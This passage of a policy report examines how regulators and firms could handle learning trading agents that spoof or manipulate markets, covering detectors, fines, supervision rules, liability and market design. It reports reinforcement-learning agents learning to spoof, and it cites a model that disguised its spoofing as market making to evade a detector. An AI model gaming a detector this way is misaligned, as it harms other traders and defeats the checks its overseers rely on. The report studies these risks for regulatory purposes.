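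The spoofer could respond by spoofing ten times from each of ten accounts. Each account would then have about 19 alerts, against 10 for an honest trader. A limit of 20 would catch only about half of the spoofer's accounts, along with perhaps three honest traders. Linking accounts with the same owner would solve this, but only if the owner were known.

The calculation also assumes that false alerts are spread evenly across traders, but they would be concentrated among those whose honest strategies resemble spoofing. If the detector flagged 8 percent of a market maker's sequences because the firm often moves large quotes after a fill, the firm would have 80 alerts, well above the limit, and another 80 the next day. Repeated alerts rule out bad luck, but they make a detector's consistent error look like repeated misconduct.

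### Who pays for the mistakes

The main objection to conduct rules is that they would punish honest firms for offering to trade. Rauterberg's preference for lower sanctions suggests the reply that firms can absorb a mistaken fine of a few dollars as a business expense, whereas a mistaken prison sentence is intolerable. Whether this reply works depends on the size of the fine, the error rate and how little market makers earn.

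The spoofer in the earlier example gained $4 per sequence. With a 95 percent chance of detection, a $5 fine costs the spoofer $4.75 per sequence on average, so spoofing is no longer profitable. A market maker that earns half a cent on each of 100 shares makes 50 cents per sequence. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the market maker's sequences, the fine costs the firm an average of 5 cents per sequence, or a tenth of its income. The firm could absorb that cost, but it would probably widen its spread to recover the money, which would make trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

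At a false-alarm rate of 7.5 percent, the same fine would cost the market maker almost 38 cents out of every 50. The market maker would do better to leave the market or to post only small orders, which the rule ignores. Even at the 1 percent rate, honest firms would pay 99 percent of all the fines in the example. Very low sanctions also fail to deter large schemes, because someone who gains $400 from a decoy would still profit after paying $5.

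If market makers did leave, spoofing could become more profitable. Gu and colleagues found that spoofers did best where the market maker's orders were sparse and far from the asset's estimated value. A badly written rule could therefore help the remaining spoofers. This is a strong objection to automatic fines for individual sequences.

This objection is weaker against a rule under which an alert only leads the regulator to ask questions. A firm with a suspicious pattern would have a chance to explain it before paying anything. The market maker could show that it reposted its quotes and that many of its large orders traded. The hedger could produce the client's request. To avoid another 14-day hearing about motives, the regulator could accept only records that existed when the firm placed the orders, such as a time-stamped message from the client.

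Rauterberg expects AI systems to operate at a speed and scale that make case-by-case regulation impracticable, which is a difficulty for requiring individual explanations. The regulator could manage only if it asked about a trader's pattern over weeks instead of about each alert. One explanation could then cover thousands of sequences, provided the same strategy had produced them.

A firm that owns a learning agent may have no client request to offer as evidence and may not know why the agent chose its large orders. The firm could still show what the orders achieve by retraining the agent in a simulated market where large orders don't tilt the book. If the agent still placed them, the firm would have good evidence that they had another use. If it stopped, the regulator could impose a modest penalty and order the firm to change the agent, without deciding whether anyone had intended to deceive.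 A firm that didn't run such a test could not complain that the regulator had relied on the pattern alone.

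## Duties and market rules that need no proof of intent

Brokers and many trading firms already have to supervise their trading programs, so a regulator can question a firm about its learning agent without a new conduct rule. The regulator can penalize poor supervision without proving that anyone meant to manipulate a market, or even that any manipulation took place.

### What the existing duties require

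The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. They must have controls "reasonably designed" to limit financial losses, block erroneous orders and ensure compliance with the law. The law includes the bans on manipulation, so these firms need some way to detect spoofing.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, has a more general supervision rule for its member firms. Since 2017 it has also required member firms' employees to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam, if they are mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing a trading algorithm, or if they supervise that work day to day.

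In the futures markets, the CFTC's Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their staff and agents diligently. Scopino proposed using this duty to address manipulation that nobody intended.

The European Union's standard, RTS 6, has applied since 2018 and is much more detailed. Firms must test an algorithm before they release or substantially update it, to make sure it does not behave in an unintended way. They must limit its orders when it first goes live, be able to cancel all its waiting orders at once, and run automatic surveillance for signs of manipulation.

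| Duty | Whom it binds | What the regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | Brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange | The controls were missing or not reasonably designed |
| FINRA's supervision rule | FINRA's member firms | The supervisory system was not reasonably designed |
| FINRA's registration rule | Developers and their supervisors at member firms | Somebody did the work without registering |
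| Regulation 166.3 | Firms and supervisors registered with the CFTC | Supervision was not diligent |
| RTS 6 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | The firm skipped a required test or control |

Of these, RTS 6 fits a learning agent best, because spoofing that nobody wanted is unintended behaviour. But a firm could comply by testing its agent on replayed prices, which don't respond to the agent's orders. Such a test might show large orders that never fill, but not how those orders affect other traders. It is also unclear when the policy of an agent that keeps learning has changed enough to count as a substantial update. If the agent retrains every night, the firm could argue that no single night's change was substantial, even if by December the agent trades very differently from the version the firm tested in January.

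The American futures rule, Regulation 166.3, has a larger gap. It doesn't apply to some firms that trade only their own money, because they don't have to register with the CFTC. In 2015, the CFTC proposed making many of these firms register and test their algorithms, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020.

### A fine for missing controls

Nasdaq's *Notice of Acceptance of AWC* (2017) sets out a settlement with Two Sigma Securities, a New York trading firm. FINRA had examined the firm on behalf of several exchanges after alerts about unusual trading. It found that between August 2012 and April 2014 Two Sigma had no specific controls or surveillance for spoofing or layering. It also found that the firm had no check that tracked how many cancellations it sent to an exchange, and had not properly documented its existing controls.

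Two Sigma accepted a censure and a $65,000 fine for these failings, without admitting or denying them. It paid another $25,000 over an order to sell 11,111 preferred shares of a small bank, about 80 times the normal daily volume. A control meant to stop such orders had failed during a trading halt.

FINRA did not accuse Two Sigma of spoofing in the settlement, so it did not need to show that anyone placed a decoy order, that a trader was misled, or what anyone intended. It could bring the same case against a firm with a learning agent if the firm had no surveillance procedures.

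FINRA has also penalized firms for ineffective surveillance. FindKnowDo's *Broker Settles FINRA Charges for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a broker whose spoofing alert went off only if a customer cancelled the decoy order within seconds of the genuine order. In thinly traded options, orders can wait for minutes, so the broker missed repeated spoofing that earned a customer more than $1 million. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA and NYSE American Charges for Market Access Failures* reports that another firm closed about 98 percent of 3,800 spoofing alerts without a substantive review.

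The weakness of these cases is that the penalties are small. Two Sigma's $65,000 penalty covered 20 months, which works out to $3,250 a month, less than the salary of one surveillance analyst. More recently, FX News Group's *FINRA fines TP ICAP Global Markets Americas* reported an $80,000 fine for a firm that lacked a reasonable system for detecting spoofing from 2020 to 2025. A firm that expects to pay so little has hardly any financial reason to find out what its agent is doing, although it may lose customers if it is censured.

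### Training an agent away from spoofing

A firm can also act earlier and train its agent not to spoof. Byrd tested this in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 sent partly random orders and 500 traded whenever the price differed from their own estimate of the share's value. The other ten were fast traders that predicted price moves from the order book, so decoy orders could fool them.

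Byrd began with a hand-written spoofing program. It bought shares, posted large buy orders just below the best bid, waited for the price to rise, then sold the shares and cancelled the orders. Byrd cut every trader's activity into sequences of 20 messages to the exchange and trained a neural network to pick out the spoofer's. The network gives each sequence a score from 0 to 1. In a test on new sequences, the chosen version missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and raised 36 false alarms. That version used only whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or to sell.

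A Q-learning agent then took the spoofer's place. Its reward was its realized profit minus a small charge for every message. It could buy at once, post a buy order a little below the market, refresh that order, cancel it, sell its shares or do nothing. After ten simulated days of training, it was spoofing. Unlike the agent in Cartea's model, it chose to cancel its orders, so its behaviour is closer to the American definition of spoofing.

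The discovery was not entirely spontaneous, because Byrd had already built a working spoofing strategy from the same six actions and had fixed the size of the orders and their distance from the best price. Still, each action is ordinary, and the reward favoured the combination only to the extent that it was profitable.

Byrd tried two ways of preventing the spoofing. One changes the reward whenever the agent closes a profitable position:

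adjusted reward = profit × (1 − spoofing score)

Suppose an honest trade earns $1,000 and a spoofed trade earns $3,000. A score of 0.9 reduces the spoofed trade's value to the agent to $300, so the agent learns to trade honestly. A score of 0.5 reduces it only to $1,500, so the agent keeps spoofing. Honest trading is worth more to the agent only when the score exceeds two-thirds.

The other method leaves the reward unchanged. Before each move, the network scores what the agent's recent activity would look like after each possible action, and the agent becomes less likely to choose high-scoring actions. This works only while the network remains attached to the agent.

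The table compares the two methods to an unrestricted agent and to one that could not post waiting orders or cancel any order. The last column shows totals for the ten order-book traders, calculated by multiplying Byrd's averages by ten.

| Agent | Average spoofing score | Agent's daily profit | Daily loss of the ten order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting orders or cancellations | 0.000 | $405 | $13,900 |
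| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7,024,000 |
| Adjusted reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $786,000 |
| Adjusted choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | $768,000 |

The guided agents earned about a third as much as the unrestricted agent. They also avoided its rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when decoy orders were filled by accident. The difference in profit may be larger than the table suggests, because the unrestricted agent in this comparison posted orders for 2,500 shares, and it made more with orders for 1,500 ($120,997 a day).

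Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof, but the last column gives some reason for doubt. The order-book traders lost almost 90 percent less to the guided agents than to the unrestricted agent, but still more than 50 times as much as when the agent could not post waiting orders. The guided agents also earned about 40 times as much as an honest strategy that Byrd wrote by hand. They may have found a legitimate use for waiting orders that the handwritten strategy missed, or a way of misleading the order-book traders that the network did not recognize, since it was trained on only one spoofer. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the network recognizes.

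Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require a set of such detectors as a good-faith effort against accidental misconduct. The experiment supports such a duty, because the guidance removed most of the harm and the firm lost mainly income it had no right to. But an agent trained against a detector may learn only to pass it, like the model in *The Agentic Regulator* that disguised its spoofing as market making.

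Under a better-designed duty, the firm could train the agent with one detector and test it with another that wasn't used in training. It could also measure how much the simulated order-book traders lose when the agent joins the market, and investigate any large increase. That measurement doesn't depend on recognizing a pattern, so it could reveal a kind of spoofing that nobody had thought of.

A one-sentence reminder seemed to reduce self-trading by the language models that Nandi and colleagues tested, but a reminder may not be enough to stop an agent that has learned to spoof because spoofing was profitable.

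### Leaving outside positions out of the reward

Guidance against spoofing would not have stopped the agent in Shearer and Rauterberg's experiment, because it manipulated the benchmark with real trades. But the agent did this only because its reward included its benchmark contracts, so a firm could prevent this by leaving those contracts out of the reward.

A duty to exclude outside positions from an agent's reward would be easy to check because the reward formula is in the training code. But a bank that holds contracts on a benchmark may want an agent to reduce the risk of its whole portfolio, and an agent with no information about the contracts can't do that. The bank could instead calculate how many shares it needs as a hedge and give the agent that number as a target. The agent would then try to buy the shares cheaply and would gain nothing from moving the benchmark.

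The outside position can still affect which agent the firm chooses. If a firm trains 20 agents on trading profit alone but keeps the one that added most to the firm's total profit, it may select a manipulator by accident. The duty would have to cover the choice between trained versions as well as the formula. Even then, the duty would not address spoofing or a pump-and-dump, which can make money through the agent's own trades.

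### Paying for the harm

Supervision rules penalize firms for failing to take precautions, but they don't necessarily compensate anyone for losses. A court could make a firm pay for the losses its program causes, either only when the firm was careless (negligence) or even when it was careful (strict liability).

An invented example shows the difference. An agent earns its owner $1,000 a day and, if nobody tests it, costs other traders $600 a day. Testing costs $100 a day and reduces the harm to $150. The firm's daily profit would be:

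| Rule | Firm tests the agent | Firm doesn't test it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $900 | $400 |
| Strict liability | $750 | $400 |

The firm tests the agent under either rule, but it pays for the remaining $150 of harm only under strict liability. If the agent earned only $200 a day, the firm would make $100 under negligence and keep the agent running, although the harm to others exceeds that profit. Under strict liability, the firm would lose $50 and switch the agent off.

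That supports strict liability only if the court measures the harm correctly. If it put the remaining harm at $1,000 instead of $150, the firm would switch off even the first agent, which is worth far more than it costs. Byrd's market shows how easily a court could make such a mistake. The ten order-book traders lost about $7 million a day to the unrestricted agent's spoofing, but the agent gained less than $62,000. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book. A court could set damages at the order-book traders' loss, which would bankrupt many firms, or at the agent's gain, which would only cancel the profit and so would not deter any firm with a chance of escaping detection.

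Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, doubts that either rule works for fast trading algorithms. Programmers cannot always predict how a market will behave, however careful they are. A tolerant negligence standard would therefore leave firms free to take risks with other people's money. A severe one would expose so many firms to liability that regulators could pursue only the worst cases. Firms might also take more risk to recover the cost of precautions.

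Yadav sees a different problem with strict liability. A toy manufacturer that expects 5 percent of its toys to be defective can estimate the damage and set money aside. A trading firm can't do the same for an error that spreads to other exchanges within seconds. The damage may also exceed what the firm owns, and Yadav suggests that such a firm may as well "go for broke". For example, if a strategy has a 1 percent chance of costing others $100 million, the expected harm is $1 million. But a firm with $10 million expects to pay only $100,000, because it can't lose more than it has.

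These objections are strongest for accidents. One of Yadav's examples is the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software flooded the New York exchanges with orders for about half an hour in 2012. The objections are weaker for spoofing by a learning agent, because its owner can foresee the spoofing, at least for a market maker trained on profit, and can test for it in a simulator. The harm also usually builds up over thousands of small episodes, so a firm that watches its agent can stop it long before the damages exceed the firm's capital. A negligence standard that specified the tests would avoid much of the uncertainty that worries Yadav, though it would leave the victims of a careful firm's agent without compensation.

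Yadav proposes making exchanges strictly liable when a disruptive trader can't cover the losses. An exchange sees the orders first and can halt trading, but it earns fees from the most active firms and may be reluctant to discipline them. Liability would give it a reason to act. The exchanges would share a fund from which injured investors could claim, and the fund would then pursue the trader. Yadav concedes that exchanges would raise their fees to pay for this. In spoofing cases, the proposal would spare investors from having to identify the firm behind an anonymous decoy order, but they would still have to show how much the decoy had cost them.

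### Changing the market instead

An exchange or a government can also make manipulation less profitable for everyone, without investigating any particular firm.

A tax on cancelled orders is the most direct measure against spoofing. In 2013 Italy introduced a 0.02 percent tax on orders that high-frequency traders changed or cancelled within half a second. It applied only to the changes and cancellations that exceeded a certain proportion of a trader's orders. In this report's opening example, the spoofer cancelled an order for 900 shares at $20.00, worth $18,000. A 0.02 percent tax on that order would take $3.60 of the $4 gain, and a slightly higher rate would make the sequence unprofitable.

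Honest traders cancel far more than this for every trade. Suppose a market maker places orders for 100 shares at $20 and cancels 999 of them for each one that fills, as the LMAX figures suggest. The same tax without exemptions would cost it about $400 per fill, while it earns 50 cents. Exempting slower cancellations, as Italy did, protects many honest orders, but an agent could learn to wait six-tenths of a second before cancelling. A tax would also have to cover orders that expire, or the agent in Cartea's model would never pay it.

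Speed bumps delay orders on their way to the exchange. The American exchange IEX uses a delay of 350 millionths of a second, which mainly protects slower traders from faster ones. A delay that short would hardly affect a spoofer, since Coscia's round of copper trades took about 1,900 times as long and Urra's episode lasted 12 seconds. Yadav favours limits on speed because they give exchanges time to stop an error from spreading.

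A delay that applied only to cancellations would be more useful against spoofing, because someone might trade against the decoy before it disappeared. But honest market makers would be unable to withdraw outdated prices quickly when news arrived. They would probably widen their spreads to cover the risk, and in Cartea's model a wider spread makes spoofing more attractive. Smaller price steps would make it less attractive by allowing narrower spreads.

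Batch auctions would change the market most. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then fill them together at a single price. Traders can't see each other's orders while a batch is open, so they can't react to a decoy until the auction is over. In their design, however, the exchange publishes the total supply and demand after each auction. A large buy order priced just below the auction price wouldn't fill, but it would appear in those totals and could mislead traders in the next batch. The exchange could publish only the price and the volume traded, but that would hide useful information from honest traders.

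| Measure | Spoofing | Real trades that move a benchmark | Pump-and-dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on cancellations | Less profitable if it covers slow cancellations and expiries | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Short delay for all orders | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Delay for cancellations only | Riskier | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Batch auctions, totals published | Harder, but possible between auctions | Possibly more expensive | Little effect |
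| Batch auctions, totals hidden | Largely prevented | Possibly more expensive | Little effect |

None of these measures does much to stop a trader who is willing to buy at a high price. A benchmark that averages trades over a whole day would be harder for such a trader to manipulate than one that depends on the last few seconds of trading, because the trader would have to outweigh many more genuine trades.

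### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England has paid more attention to trading agents than most central banks have, although its main concern is financial stability. Its April 2025 report on AI in finance warned that trading models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also considered the possibility that models would collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it.

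In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was simulating AI risks and working with other countries to understand how agents might affect trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's description of its approach as "wait-and-see".

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a conference in Portugal in June. She argued that AI capabilities were improving at an accelerating rate and that central banks should prepare for more surprises. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve everything an agent does.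 Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank is also exploring "kill switches" for trading.

A kill switch would limit the damage from an agent that somebody has caught misbehaving. It is less useful against spoofing, which can go on for months without visible disruption before anybody notices the pattern and can use the switch.

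In a speech in London on 11 November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In May 2024, he had warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if such systems went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. That approach suits a duty to supervise because it identifies a responsible person in advance and doesn't depend on what that person wanted. Later in November 2026, the whole committee examined what happens if many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

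These warnings are mostly about the future. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80 percent of firms used AI agents, but only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. The figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which adds that only about 100 firms completed the survey. Outside companies provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A firm that lacks this understanding and relies on its supplier could hardly show that it had tested a purchased trading agent for spoofing.

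In May 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig said the US agency might introduce rules on how exchanges and other regulated firms use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that Selig did not want to stifle innovation but thought programs for trading or financial advice would need guardrails. In September, the CFTC announced a public forum on AI and "agentic finance" for 28 October 2026, to bring together regulators and the people who build these systems.

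Any new CFTC rule on trading agents would have to deal with trading firms' objections to giving the agency their source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly to such access in the proposal that the CFTC withdrew in 2020. For a learning agent, the CFTC would learn less from the code that sends the orders, which would reveal little, than from the reward function, the record of which trained versions the firm rejected, and a working copy of the agent to run in a simulated market.
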